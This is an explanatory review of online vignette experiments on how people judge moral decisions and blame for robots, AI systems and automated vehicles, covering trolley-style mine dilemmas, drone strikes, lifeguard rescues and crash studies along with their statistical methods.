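# Online vignette studies of moral judgments about robot and AI decisions

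## What is a vignette study of a machine's moral decision?

A vignette study is an experiment in which people read or watch a short fictional scenario and then answer questions about it. Since about 2015, psychologists, roboticists and legal scholars have used such studies to learn how people judge moral decisions made by robots, self-driving cars and AI systems, including whether the machine acted wrongly, what it should have done and how much blame it deserves. Participants usually answer online, in a few minutes, for a small payment. Well-known examples include the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare, with results published in 2018, and a set of 2015 experiments about a runaway train in a mine. Researchers still dispute whether the answers predict how people respond to real machines, and whether engineers should build these judgments into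 AI.

A vignette study is an experiment rather than just an opinion poll because the researcher deliberately changes the story. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, stress the importance of varying the features that matter to the question and holding the rest constant. If two groups read stories that differ by only one word, and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to that word.

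### Why researchers use stories

Psychologists can tempt people to cheat in a laboratory and watch what they do, but Malle and Scheutz point out in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) that live experiments are not feasible for decisions as serious as whether a robot should let one person die to save four. They add that nobody yet knew the exact properties of the robots that might make life-and-death decisions, so researchers had to describe possible robots and see how people reacted. They also expected those reactions to shift as real robots and media coverage changed, so the results of any single study partly depend on when it was run.

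Aguinis and Bradley report the long-standing criticism that vignette experiments show what can happen but not what does happen outside the experiment. They advise against the method when the pressure of the real situation matters and a page of text cannot reproduce it, as in a corporate merger. The pressure of deciding what to do about a runaway cart seems even harder to reproduce.

### The trolley problem

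Most of the stories derive from one thought experiment. Philippa Foot posed it in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named it the trolley problem and developed many variants. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead. A bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. The question is whether the bystander should throw the switch.

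A consequentialist judges an act by its results and would say the bystander should divert the trolley, because one death is better than five. A deontologist asks whether the act follows moral rules, and a rule against killing seems to forbid sending a trolley at someone who was safe. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, count consequentialism and deontology among the philosophical perspectives that have most influenced moral psychology. Psychologists often call the choice that saves more lives "utilitarian", after the best-known form of consequentialism.

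These labels describe choices better than they describe people. Someone can throw the switch without holding any theory about consequences, and some deontologists allow switching because the one death is a side effect of the rescue, not the means to it. Many people who would throw the switch would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although both acts kill one person to save the same number.

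### A delivery robot on a hill

Suppose a research team wants to know whether people judge a robot and a human differently for the same act. The team writes this story (invented here, along with all its results):

> A delivery robot is taking a loaded cart down a steep street when the cart's brake fails. Three people at the bottom of the hill have not noticed. If the cart rolls on, it will kill all three. The robot can steer the cart into an alley, where it would kill a woman unloading a van. The robot steers the cart into the alley.

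In the other version "courier" replaces "delivery robot" and "robot". Nothing else changes.

The team then recruits readers from an online panel, a marketplace whose members do short tasks for money. Malle and Scheutz recruited 633 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $0.50 each. Researchers across the field worry about how carefully panel members read and how closely they resemble the general population.

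Software randomly assigns each participant to one of the two versions. This makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics, liking for robots and other traits, including those the team didn't measure. The textbook chapter *Experimental Design* notes that psychologists rarely use random sampling, which the team would need to make the participants resemble the public. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the word "robot" changed these participants' answers, but much less confident about what share of a country would agree with them.

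An attention check follows the story, asking something that anyone who read it can answer, such as what the woman was unloading. Malle and Scheutz asked two such questions; 24.6% of participants got one wrong and 3.8% got both wrong. Researchers should decide before seeing any results whether to exclude everyone who missed a question or only those who missed both.

Then the team asks for the judgment: "Was it morally wrong that the robot steered the cart into the alley?" If 200 people read each version, 84 of those who read about the courier (42%) might answer yes, compared with 60 of those who read about the robot (30%).

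A careful team would add two more groups, one reading that the robot let the cart roll on and the other that the courier did. Without them, the team can't tell whether readers judge robots more leniently in general or only when robots intervene. Statisticians call the second pattern an interaction because the effect of one feature (who made the decision) depends on another (whether they intervened).

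### Permissible, wrong, blameworthy

The team could have asked a different question. Bertram Malle, the psychologist behind the mine-train experiments, sorted the possible questions in a review of the field, and they differ more than they seem to.

| Question | Usual moment | What the reader mainly weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to steer? | Before the decision | The action, set against a rule or standard |
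| What should the agent do? | Before the decision | The same, but the answer picks out one option |
| Was steering morally wrong? | After the decision | The action and the agent's reasons |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | After the decision | Cause, intention, reasons, and whether the agent could and should have prevented the harm |

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, calls the top two questions "norm judgments". Blame judgments draw on the most information and are the only one of the four types that readily covers accidents.

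One reader can therefore give answers that seem to conflict but are consistent. She may think the courier was permitted to steer, since three lives were at stake, but not obliged to. She may still call steering wrong because he deliberately sent the cart at a woman who was in no danger. And she may blame him only a little for a choice he made in two seconds, but a lot if she learns that he skipped the morning brake check.

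Some evidence suggests that people don't use "wrong" to mean simply "not permissible". In a trolley-type study that Malle describes, 65% of the people asked about permissibility said that switching was permissible. If the two terms meant the same thing, about 35% of those asked whether switching was wrong should have said yes, but 49% did. These were separate groups, though, so the comparison cannot show that any one person held both views. *Within your rights*, by Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, reports four experiments with 1,438 participants in which the same person answered several questions. The stories described everyday acts, such as a passenger refusing to swap seats so that newlyweds can sit together, or a man mowing his lawn early on a Sunday. On average, participants rated such acts as both bad and permissible. Ratings of permissibility followed whether participants thought the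 agent had a right to act that way, and ratings of wrongness followed what they thought of the agent's character.

Malle lists several other studies that found almost no difference between the questions. He suspects this is because of their designs. Researchers asked about acts already done, which invites people to interpret a question about permissibility as one about wrongness, and used sliding scales for what most people treat as a yes-or-no matter. Murray and colleagues attribute the result to the stories, which seldom allowed the two judgments to differ. Either way, a result about permissibility is weak evidence about blame. In studies of machines, the choice of question may even determine whether people appear to judge humans and machines differently. Malle cites two papers in which blame varied with the different justifications that people granted to humans and machines, while answers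 about what the agent should do did not.

Two related questions are also confused with moral judgments. "Would you steer?" has people predict their own conduct, and Malle reviews evidence that the pattern of answers differs from that for moral judgments. "Who should pay?" concerns financial responsibility, which the mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), on harm from generative AI, separates from moral blame.

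### One version each, or both?

In the invented study each person reads one version, which makes it a between-subjects design. People who read about the robot never learn that there is a courier, so they cannot adjust their answers to look consistent. The weakness is that each group uses its own standard of comparison. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum demonstrated this problem by asking one group to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, presumably because people compared 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit ones. Similarly, in the cart study, a blame rating of 50 may mean "a lot, for a machine" when given to the robot and "about average, for a person" when given to the courier.

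In a within-subject design, every participant reads both versions. Each person judges both by the same standard and serves as their own comparison, so the researcher needs fewer participants. But anyone who reads the same story twice, once with a courier and once with a robot, can guess what the study is about, and may give matching answers to be fair or different ones to be helpful. The order of the versions also matters. Researchers deal with order by counterbalancing, in which half the participants see the robot version first and half see the courier version first, but this doesn't stop participants from guessing the study's purpose.

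Many studies mix the two. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of robots that receive unsafe commands, showed every participant all ten scenarios but randomly varied whether the robot in each one obeyed, refused with an expression of concern, or refused and proposed something safer.

### Reading the result

The gap between 42% and 30% is 12 percentage points. Because 42 is 1.4 times 30, it is also correct to say that the courier drew 40% more condemnation than the robot. The second description sounds far more dramatic, so it helps to look for the two original percentages.

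Researchers usually use the p-value to judge whether chance could have produced the gap. For these numbers it is about 0.012. If the version made no difference, and everything else the calculation assumes were true, a gap of 12 points or more in either direction would turn up in about 12 of every 1,000 such studies. The calculation assumes that chance alone produced the gap, so it cannot also give the probability that this is so. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this misreading, which here would mean a 1.2% probability that the result is a fluke, among the common errors. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less.

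The p-value depends heavily on the number of participants. With 50 people per version instead of 200, the same 42% and 30% would give a p-value of about 0.21. With 5,000 per version, a trivial gap of 37% against 35% would give about 0.04. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, is often more useful. For the cart study it runs from roughly 3 to 21 points, so people might treat robots only slightly more gently or much more gently.

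For ratings on a scale, researchers report an effect size. Suppose the team also asks for blame from 0 to 100, and the courier averages 54 and the robot 46, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) of 32. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

$$d = \frac{54 - 46}{32} = 0.25$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though Mondal, Sukrita and colleagues (2026) warn in *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values* that these thresholds need interpreting in context. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen courier reader gives more blame than a randomly chosen robot reader about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Papers that compare several groups often report eta squared instead, which is the share of the total variation in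 answers associated with the group people were in. Here it would be about 1.5%, with the rest of the variation occurring among people who read the same story.

All of this assumes that the team did not search its data for a significant result to report. With four moral questions and no real difference between the versions, the chance that at least one question yields a p-value below 0.05 is about 19% if the answers are independent ($1 - 0.95^4$). The standard defence is preregistration, in which the team posts its design and analysis plan in a public archive before it sees the results, and then reports every analysis it planned. For the cart study, the plan would include wrongness as the main question and a fixed rule for handling failed attention checks. Researchers who skip this step can fool themselves in good faith by settling on a hypothesis after the data have suggested it.

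### What an answer might stand for

If the 12-point gap is real and the team did everything properly, the study has at least measured opinions about fictional characters, and these readers condemned the courier more often than the robot. But some people who read the robot version may have answered "not wrong" because they think nothing a robot does can be morally wrong, rather than because they think it chose well. In the early studies that Malle and Scheutz describe, about 30% of participants dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent at all.

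The experiment measured clicks on a web page, not what people do after a real death on their own street, where they might sue, boycott the company, attack the next robot they see, or do nothing. A manager at the delivery company would need other evidence linking the two before using the same gap to predict that the public will be less angry if a robot does what the vignette describes than if a courier does.

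No participant said that robots should be built to steer, though an engineer might read the gap that way. The team asked whether one robot did wrong on one occasion, and a person can answer "no" while opposing a fleet of robots programmed to redirect runaway carts at bystanders. The team could learn what people favour by asking about the programming directly. A larger sample would not settle whether engineers ought to do what people favour, because that is a moral question.

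*When Robots Say No* used vignette ratings to set simple decision rules for a simulated robot and to evaluate its behaviour, but kept the blame ratings out of the reward that trained it. Because the participants came largely from a single ethnic and language community, the paper treated its estimates as starting values to be re-estimated with a more varied group.

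## Do people judge a robot and a human differently in the same dilemma?

The invented cart experiment is a simplified copy of a real one, which Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and three colleagues published in 2015 as *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* In the subtitle they claimed that people hold robots to different moral norms from humans. Over the next ten years, members of the group reran the story many times, in several wordings and in two countries. They now defend a narrower claim than the one in the subtitle, and part of it depends on whose answers a researcher leaves out.

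### A train in a coal mine

In one version of the dilemma, a repairman inspecting the rail switches in a coal mine sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues on its path, it will hit a massive wall and kill all four. If he switches it onto a side rail, it will slow down and they will live, but it will kill a miner working there who is wearing a headset to block the noise of a power tool. In the other version, "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" replaces the repairman. The team chose a mine because readers can picture it more easily than the usual trolley scenario, and because a robot could plausibly do the same job.

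In the first experiment, which had 157 participants, 65% of those who judged the repairman said switching the train was morally permissible, compared with 78% of those who judged the robot. The 13-point gap was not statistically significant by the usual cutoff (p = .08). If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 27 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a very large one.

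Participants also rated blame from 0 to 100. The repairman's average blame was 47.7 when he switched the train and 24.7 when he didn't, while the robot's was 41.5 and 34.3. Switching the train roughly doubled the man's blame but raised the robot's much less.

In the second experiment, 159 people judged whether what the agent did was morally wrong. When the agent switched the train, 49% called the human's choice wrong and 13% the robot's. When the agent let the train run on, 15% called the human's choice wrong and 30% the robot's. Blame ratings again followed this pattern. The human received 60 for switching the train and 12 for letting it run on, while the robot received 40 and 29. If the groups were equal, about 40 people read each version, so 49% against 13% is roughly 20 people against five.

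The group called this difference the human-robot asymmetry. People excuse a robot for a sacrifice they would hold against a human, and they blame a robot for failing to act when they would forgive a human. Later work separated these two effects, but other researchers often combined them into a single claim about what people want from machines. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, for example, cites the 2015 results as evidence that people expect AI agents to make the utilitarian choice and may even consider them obliged to.

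### When the one death stops the train

In the original story, the lone miner's death is a side effect, because the side rail would have slowed the train even if nobody had been standing there. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, rewrote the story so that the train slows because it hits him, which makes his death the means of saving the others. People usually accept such a killing less readily, as with the man on the footbridge. They recruited 199 people, who first judged either the human or the robot and then the other in the same situation.

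The asymmetry did not appear in the first judgment. Participants condemned action more often than inaction (36% against 16%) and blamed it more (41.6 against 21.5), whether the agent was a human or a robot. Scheutz and Malle took this to mean that people hold humans and robots to the same standard when the killing is instrumental. The experiment was large enough to detect the very large 2015 gap in wrongness judgments again, but it would probably have missed a gap a third that size. Scheutz and Malle also acknowledged that the new text, unlike the 2015 text, stressed that the four miners "can be saved" and "would survive", and that some readers might have seen the killing in the 2015 story as instrumental too.

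The second judgments showed how much the comparison depends on order, as the 2015 experiments had. Among people who judged the human first, 39% thought his intervention wrong, and then only 24% thought the robot's wrong. Among those who judged the robot first, 33% thought its intervention wrong. Judgments of inaction shifted even more. Only 14% condemned the repairman for standing by when they judged him first, but 35% did so after judging a robot that stood by. Scheutz and Malle speculate that letting fate take its course looks like "passive machine behavior" once a reader has seen a machine do it, and that people expect better of a man. This is Birnbaum's problem of shifting standards, and showing everyone both stories does not remove it, because the standard then depends on which story came first.

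### Drawings, and a change of wording

The 2015 story had no picture of the robot. In 2016, Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues added drawings of a human repairman, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and a stationary AI that watched the tracks through surveillance cameras. The text was the same for both robots.

The first of the three experiments had 633 participants, about 20 for each of its 32 versions. With the original wording, people blamed the human more for acting (47.9) than for not acting (27.8), but blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for not acting (31.4) than for acting (24.0). They blamed the humanoid robot and the AI more for acting, as they did the human. The researchers tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot to sacrifice one person for many, but only if it looks like a machine.

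That conclusion needs a direct comparison between the two robots, which gave only weak evidence of a difference. People blamed the mechanical robot 7.4 points more for inaction than for action, and the humanoid 10.3 points less (p = .11 for the contrast). One robot can differ reliably from the human while the other does not, without the robots differing reliably from each other. This experiment therefore does not establish that a small drawing beside the text changes how people judge a robot, though it may well do so.

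Half the participants read a version that replaced "switch the train onto the side rail" with "direct the train toward the single miner", which describes the same action but mentions the victim. With that wording, the asymmetry between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared. Scheutz and Malle used the same phrase in their version where the death is a means. The phrase alone might have removed the asymmetry there, so their experiment can't show whether the moral structure of the act had any effect.

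The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the result of the first. People blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting, including the mechanical robot. In a third experiment, with 423 participants, the agent could save the train's passengers by opening a chute and dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks. Without pictures, participants blamed the human 53.0 for acting and 22.3 for not acting, and the robot 26.4 either way. The paper gives a p-value of .031 for this contrast, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about .06 in a two-sided test, which is the usual kind. With pictures, the contrast between the human and the mechanical robot had a p-value of .08. Taken together, the three experiments lean toward the paper's conclusion, but none of them would persuade a sceptic on its own.

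None of the three experiments found a reliable difference between the human and the robot when people were asked whether the act was wrong. The figures were 49% and 13% in 2015, but 25% and 18% in the third experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The same story in Japan

Nearly all of this evidence came from Americans on one website. An earlier Japanese version of the story had not shown the American blame pattern, though its method differed in several ways. Hristova and Grinberg's *Should Robots Kill?*, a Bulgarian study of human and artificial agents in similar dilemmas, had partly agreed with the 2015 results but used a small sample. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, set out to make a proper comparison. One professional translated the English story into Japanese, a second translated it back without seeing the original, and the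 researchers reconciled the differences.

The researchers expected culture to affect norms more than blame. They reasoned that societies teach norms about sacrificing people, whereas blame depends on working out causes and intentions, which people do in similar ways everywhere. They also drew on the idea from cross-cultural research that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, so sacrificing someone may have worse social consequences for a Japanese person than for an American. A robot has no such relationships, so Japanese participants might be more willing to let a robot do it.

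In the first experiment, with 503 usable responses from a Japanese crowdsourcing service, 64.7% thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train and 54.8% for the human. The second experiment used the chute story and ran at the same time with Japanese students and American Mechanical Turk workers, of whom 712 and 422 remained after exclusions. Among the Japanese, 50.6% thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute and 39.7% for the human. Among the Americans, the figures were 54.8% and 56.8%, a negligible difference.

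Blame was more similar across the two countries. In the second experiment, the combined samples blamed the human and the robot about equally for acting (41.2 for the human and 42.4 for the robot), but blamed the robot more for not acting (23.7, compared with 14.3 for the human). The American results pointed in the same direction but were not significant on their own. The gap grew to almost 17 points among people who had said that intervening was permissible before learning that the agent had not intervened, for whom inaction most clearly breaks a norm.

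The researchers also showed participants six pictures of robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. Japanese participants tended to choose two of the more machine-like pictures, but what people had imagined was unrelated to their moral judgments. This is some evidence against the 2016 claim about appearance, though asking people afterwards what they pictured is a less sensitive test than showing them a drawing.

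### What happened to the 2015 result

The table compares blame ratings across the line of experiments. It leaves out the failed replication, whose averages the team did not report in the same form, and the conditions with the victim-centred wording.

| Experiment | Human acts | Robot acts | Human holds back | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, first | 47.7 | 41.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 |
| 2015, second | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
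| 2016, first (mechanical robot) | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| 2016, third, text only | 53.0 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| 2016, third, with picture (mechanical robot) | 49.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| 2021, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| 2021, Japan and US | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In all seven rows, people blamed the robot that held back more than the human who held back, though the difference was often small. The 2015 study also found that people were more lenient towards a robot that made the sacrifice. That leniency was large in the 2016 experiments and absent in 2021.

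Some of that change probably comes from the analysis. Participants who deny that a robot can be a moral agent often set its blame slider to zero. The 2016 averages include these participants, but Komatsu and colleagues excluded them in 2021 before calculating averages. In the first 2016 experiment, about a third of those who judged the mechanical robot rejected it as a target of blame. If all of them answered zero, the other participants' averages would be 50% higher than the reported ones, about 36 for acting and 47 for not acting. The human's averages were 47.9 and 27.8, so excluding the zeros would shift most of the difference between robot and human from action to inaction.

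There is a good reason to remove these participants, since someone who thinks the question makes no sense isn't judging the decision. But the removal happens after random assignment and affects only the robot group, because nobody in the human group says that a repairman cannot be blamed. The people left in the robot group are willing to treat a machine as a moral agent, and they may be readier to blame in general. So the finding that the agent's decision matters differently for humans and robots is better supported than the finding that the difference is in how people judge inaction. If the exclusion raises the robot's ratings for action and inaction by a similar amount, it shifts the second result but not the first.

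Judgments about norms suffer much less from this problem. In the 2021 chute experiment, fewer than 5% of participants rejected the robot when they explained what was permissible, compared with 18% when they explained blame. The group had already changed its mind about norms. Komatsu and colleagues report that when Scheutz and Malle repeated the original American experiment, participants applied indistinguishable norms to the human and the robot. A reanalysis of the 2015 permissibility data, on 127 people, put permissibility at 73.5% for the robot and 65.4% for the human (p = .36). In a 2021 book chapter, also called *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz summarised their research by saying that people impose the same norms on human and artificial agents when deciding what they should do.

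The fullest account is *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, a set of thirteen studies that Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues published in *Cognition* in 2025. They concluded that people hold humans and robots to similar norms, and that the lasting difference is that people blame humans less than robots for declining to make the sacrifice. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who edited the special issue in which the paper appeared, cited it in his *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* as an example of how many experiments a satisfying theory of these judgments will need. He counted more than twenty studies in that paper and a companion on euthanasia.

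The later difference is smaller than the one reported in 2015 and reverses its emphasis. The 2015 paper suggested that people permit robots to kill one person to save several. The later experiments suggest that people don't permit robots to do this any more than they permit humans to. Instead, people are more forgiving of a repairman who can't bring himself to pull the switch than of a robot that doesn't pull it. These experiments don't support building robots to follow a different moral rule from humans, except perhaps in Japan, though an engineer who read only the 2015 paper's subtitle might have done so.

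The difference is also modest. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect of d = 0.25 for the asymmetry across studies with more than 3,000 American participants. In their second experiment, the blame gap after inaction was d = 0.36, about midway between the conventional thresholds for small and medium effects.

### A missile and a child

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, examines whether people still forgive humans who refuse to sacrifice someone when the setting changes. Its scenario comes from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike on them, but a child is inside the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

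The first study had 720 participants, who earned $0.35 for about three and a half minutes' work. They blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling and less for launching. By contrast, in the mine dilemma people blamed a human less than a machine for refusing to sacrifice one person to save others. The team measured the gap after subtracting the overall effects of agent and decision, which makes the human and machine differences equal and opposite. After this adjustment, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. In a second study, with 549 people and only the AI as the machine, the difference was 9.6 points in each direction.

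Participants wanted much the same thing from pilots and machines. In the second and third studies, the team asked what the agent should do before revealing its decision, and 83.0% said that the human should launch, 83.1% the AI and 80.0% the drone. Malle and his co-authors therefore looked for the difference in the excuses that people allow. A pilot who launches is following an approved plan, and a pilot who cancels is going against it. They suggest that a machine seems to stand outside the chain of command, so an order protects it less and binds it less tightly.

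The third study, with 556 people, tested this idea in two ways. The story now called the drone "autonomous" only once, which the team hoped would make it seem more like part of the military. The difference in blame between the drone and the pilot shrank and was no longer significant. In another version, the pilot checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. People blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the authorised pilot only 8.5 points more. The p-value for that change was .07, so the explanation is promising but unproven. It at least accounts for the reversal between the two settings, because nobody had ordered the repairman to switch the train, so he had no approved plan to go against.

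The exclusion problem is also especially severe in these studies. Malle and colleagues excluded the 29% of participants who denied that the AI could be a moral agent and the 51% who denied that the drone could. The first study's results for the drone therefore describe a minority of those who read the story, and perhaps an unusual one.

### The fisherman and the drunken motorboaters

Every story so far offers a choice between acting and refusing to act. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that this mixes up two possible attitudes. People might want robots to save the most lives, or they might find a robot that does nothing harder to understand, since there seems little reason to have given it the job. So they removed the option of doing nothing. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall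 into cold water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to reach only the pair or the fisherman, and must choose between saving more lives and saving the one person who did nothing wrong.

They ran eight experiments on versions of this story, with 3,752 participants in total. In the first, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the rescue on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the robot's choice to save the fisherman one point higher than its choice to save the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was about a third of a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Here people approved less of the robot when it made the utilitarian choice, which doesn't fit the idea that they want utilitarian machines.

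Two follow-up experiments in a Helsinki library (186 and 266 participants after exclusions) varied the robot, and their results complicate the 2016 finding about appearance. Participants judged an android that could think for itself most harshly for saving the motorboaters, while their judgments of a floating drone that only followed its programming did not clearly differ from those of the human. With the descriptions swapped, so that the drone could think for itself and the android only followed its programming, participants judged both machines more harshly than the human. People had judged the human-looking robot like a human in the mine dilemma, but in the water dilemma a human-like body or a human-like mind seems to have been enough for them to judge a robot more harshly than a human.

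The results of these three experiments warrant some caution because each depends on an interaction between agent and decision with a p-value just under .05 (.040, .042 and .038). Three such values in a row would be unlikely if the effect were solid, since some should then be much smaller. The team had not preregistered the experiments. A fourth experiment, with 446 people and only one motorboater, found no such interaction.

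The later, larger studies make the work more persuasive. The Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio put the robot version on its website, and about 19,000 people answered. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, rescuing the fisherman averaged 6.32 and rescuing the drunk pair 2.94. When a mechanical fault had caused the crash, so that nobody was to blame, rescuing the pair rated slightly higher, at 5.10 against 4.93 for the fisherman. Visitors chose to take part, and the survey had no human lifeguard for comparison, so it can show what people want from a robot but not whether they want something different from a person. Sundvall and colleagues then ran preregistered experiments, with 912, 811 and 915 participants after exclusions, that varied who was guilty. In the last experiment, where the victims were all equally innocent or equally guilty, people preferred rescuing the larger number. Across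 the studies, judgments of humans and robots differed most when the agent made the choice that participants disliked most.

That last result may connect the boat and mine dilemmas. In both, people seem to judge a robot more strictly than a human for breaking whichever norm the story makes most important, which is saving four lives in the mine and not leaving an innocent man behind in the water. The missile strike doesn't fit this pattern, because participants blamed the human more than the machine for refusing to launch, even though more than four in five wanted the launch. To keep the general rule, one would have to say that a soldier who disobeys breaks two norms at once. Malle and colleagues think something close to this, but the experiment that might have confirmed it fell short of statistical significance (p = .07).

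Sundvall and colleagues describe a study in which people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human one for medicating a patient by force, but no more harshly, and sometimes less, for refusing to do so. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2025) asked whether machine drivers should be more utilitarian than human ones. Bonnefon describes their subject as the gap between what people find acceptable from a human driver in a dilemma and what they find acceptable from a machine. Such a gap would be a difference in norms, which researchers have mostly stopped finding in the mine experiments. But a driver who swerves may be choosing between his own life and a stranger's, a choice the repairman at the switch in the mine dilemma never faces.

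In all these experiments, the choice affects people's judgments far more than who makes it. In the 2021 chute study, sacrificing the miner added 23 points of blame compared with holding back, while replacing the human with a robot added less than six. In the boat story with one motorboater, the decision about whom to rescue accounted for about 46% of the variation in approval after setting aside variation due to the other factors (partial eta squared), and the type of lifeguard accounted for 0.1%.

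## When a machine causes harm, who is blamed, and why?

Few machines will face a choice like the repairman's in the mine. An automated van is more likely to hit somebody by accident, and a software agent is more likely to break a law while finishing a task. Stories about such events also include more people to blame, since every machine has a maker and most have an owner or a user. Researchers agree that people will blame a machine for harm, but disagree about whether people blame it more than a human who did the same thing, and about how blaming the machine affects the blame given to everyone else involved.

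### Crashes

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 259 people in China a short story about a supermarket delivery. The driver swerves to avoid a vehicle that has suddenly changed lane, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. One group read about a human driver and the other about a fully automated vehicle. On a scale from 1 to 10, blame averaged 6.73 for the machine and 5.24 for the human (d = 0.59).

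The team put the same questions to two language models from 2023, in 117 separate chats for each version. GPT-4 gave the machine 6.72 and the human 3.80, while GPT-3.5 gave them 6.38 and 5.35. GPT-4's effect size (d) was 3.05, about five times that of the human participants. The gap between its two scores was only twice as wide as theirs, but its answers varied much less from chat to chat than people's answers do, which inflates d.

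In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025, *Who's to Blame*) used stories in which a human and an autonomous machine both contribute to harm on the road, in medicine or in the military. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and blamed a human or a machine to a similar degree for doing so. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars that a human and a machine drive together, one as the main driver and the other as a backup who can intervene. When only one of them made the mistake that killed a pedestrian, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more.

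| Study | Who judged | What each story contained | Whom the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Du (2022), reanalysed by Chu and colleagues | 325 people in China | One driver at fault, human or machine | Human driver, or driving system plus manufacturer | Machine 7.92, human 7.42 |
| Chu and colleagues | 259 people in China | One unlucky driver, human or machine | Human driver, or driving system plus manufacturer | Machine 6.73, human 5.24 |
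| Awad and colleagues | Almost 5,000 people | Human and machine sharing one car | Each driver | Whoever erred; the human if both did |
| Meier and colleagues | 628 people | Human and machine both acting | Each agent | Whoever broke the norm |

Differences in what readers compare explain part of the conflict. Each reader of the Chinese stories saw only one kind of driver, so each group could apply its own standard, as Birnbaum's volunteers did with the numbers 9 and 221. Someone who reads only about an automated car may be comparing it with a car that doesn't crash, while someone who reads about a human and a machine in the same story can easily compare them with each other.

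The wording of the question matters too. Chu and colleagues asked how much blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" deserved, and compared the answer with the blame for one human driver. A participant who thought the software blameless could still have given the pair a high blame score because of the company. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) describes two earlier crash studies in which people blamed an automated car less than they blamed the driver of an ordinary one. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though. In a set of American experiments that César Hidalgo and colleagues published in 2021, the question named only the driver, and people still held a driverless car more responsible than a human driver for accidents that began with a falling tree, or with a pedestrian or dog running into the road.

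I'd be inclined to give most weight to the scenario.

Meier and Awad used stories with a clear mistake, and readers blame whoever made it. In the falling-tree and lane-change stories, nobody has clearly done wrong, so readers must decide what the driver should have foreseen, and they may expect more of a machine. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* supports this explanation. In five of its six crash scenarios, people blamed the automated vehicle more than a human driver in the same circumstances. In the sixth, the pattern sharply reversed, and a follow-up traced the reversal to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the incident.

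Chu and colleagues call the extra blame a bias but leave open whether it is unreasonable. People may fairly hold an advanced product to a higher standard than a human with ordinary reflexes, and harsh judgments may push manufacturers to improve the product.

### Outcomes and intentions

Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from more than 80 experiments that people judge machines mainly by the outcomes of their actions, and humans more by their intentions. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested this again in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), with 625 people in the UK. Participants read nine stories about "Alice". The researchers described her as a human to one group and as a machine to four others. In one story she digs through a grave that she hasn't noticed, and in another she consistently gives female employees smaller raises. Participants rated how harmful, intentional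 and wrong each action was.

The team then fitted equations that predict wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), with all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$W_{\text{human}} = 0.161 + 0.372\,I + 0.204\,H + 0.226\,HI$$

$$W_{\text{machine}} = 0.199 + 0.216\,I + 0.334\,H + 0.158\,HI$$

For a serious accident, with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1, the equations give 0.38 for the human and 0.50 for the machine. For a deliberate act that does moderate harm, with harm at 0.5 and intention at 0.9, they give 0.70 for the human and 0.63 for the machine. A machine can therefore be judged more harshly than a human for a serious accident and less harshly for deliberate wrongdoing, even if people judge all machines in the same way. This would explain much of the disagreement in this literature.

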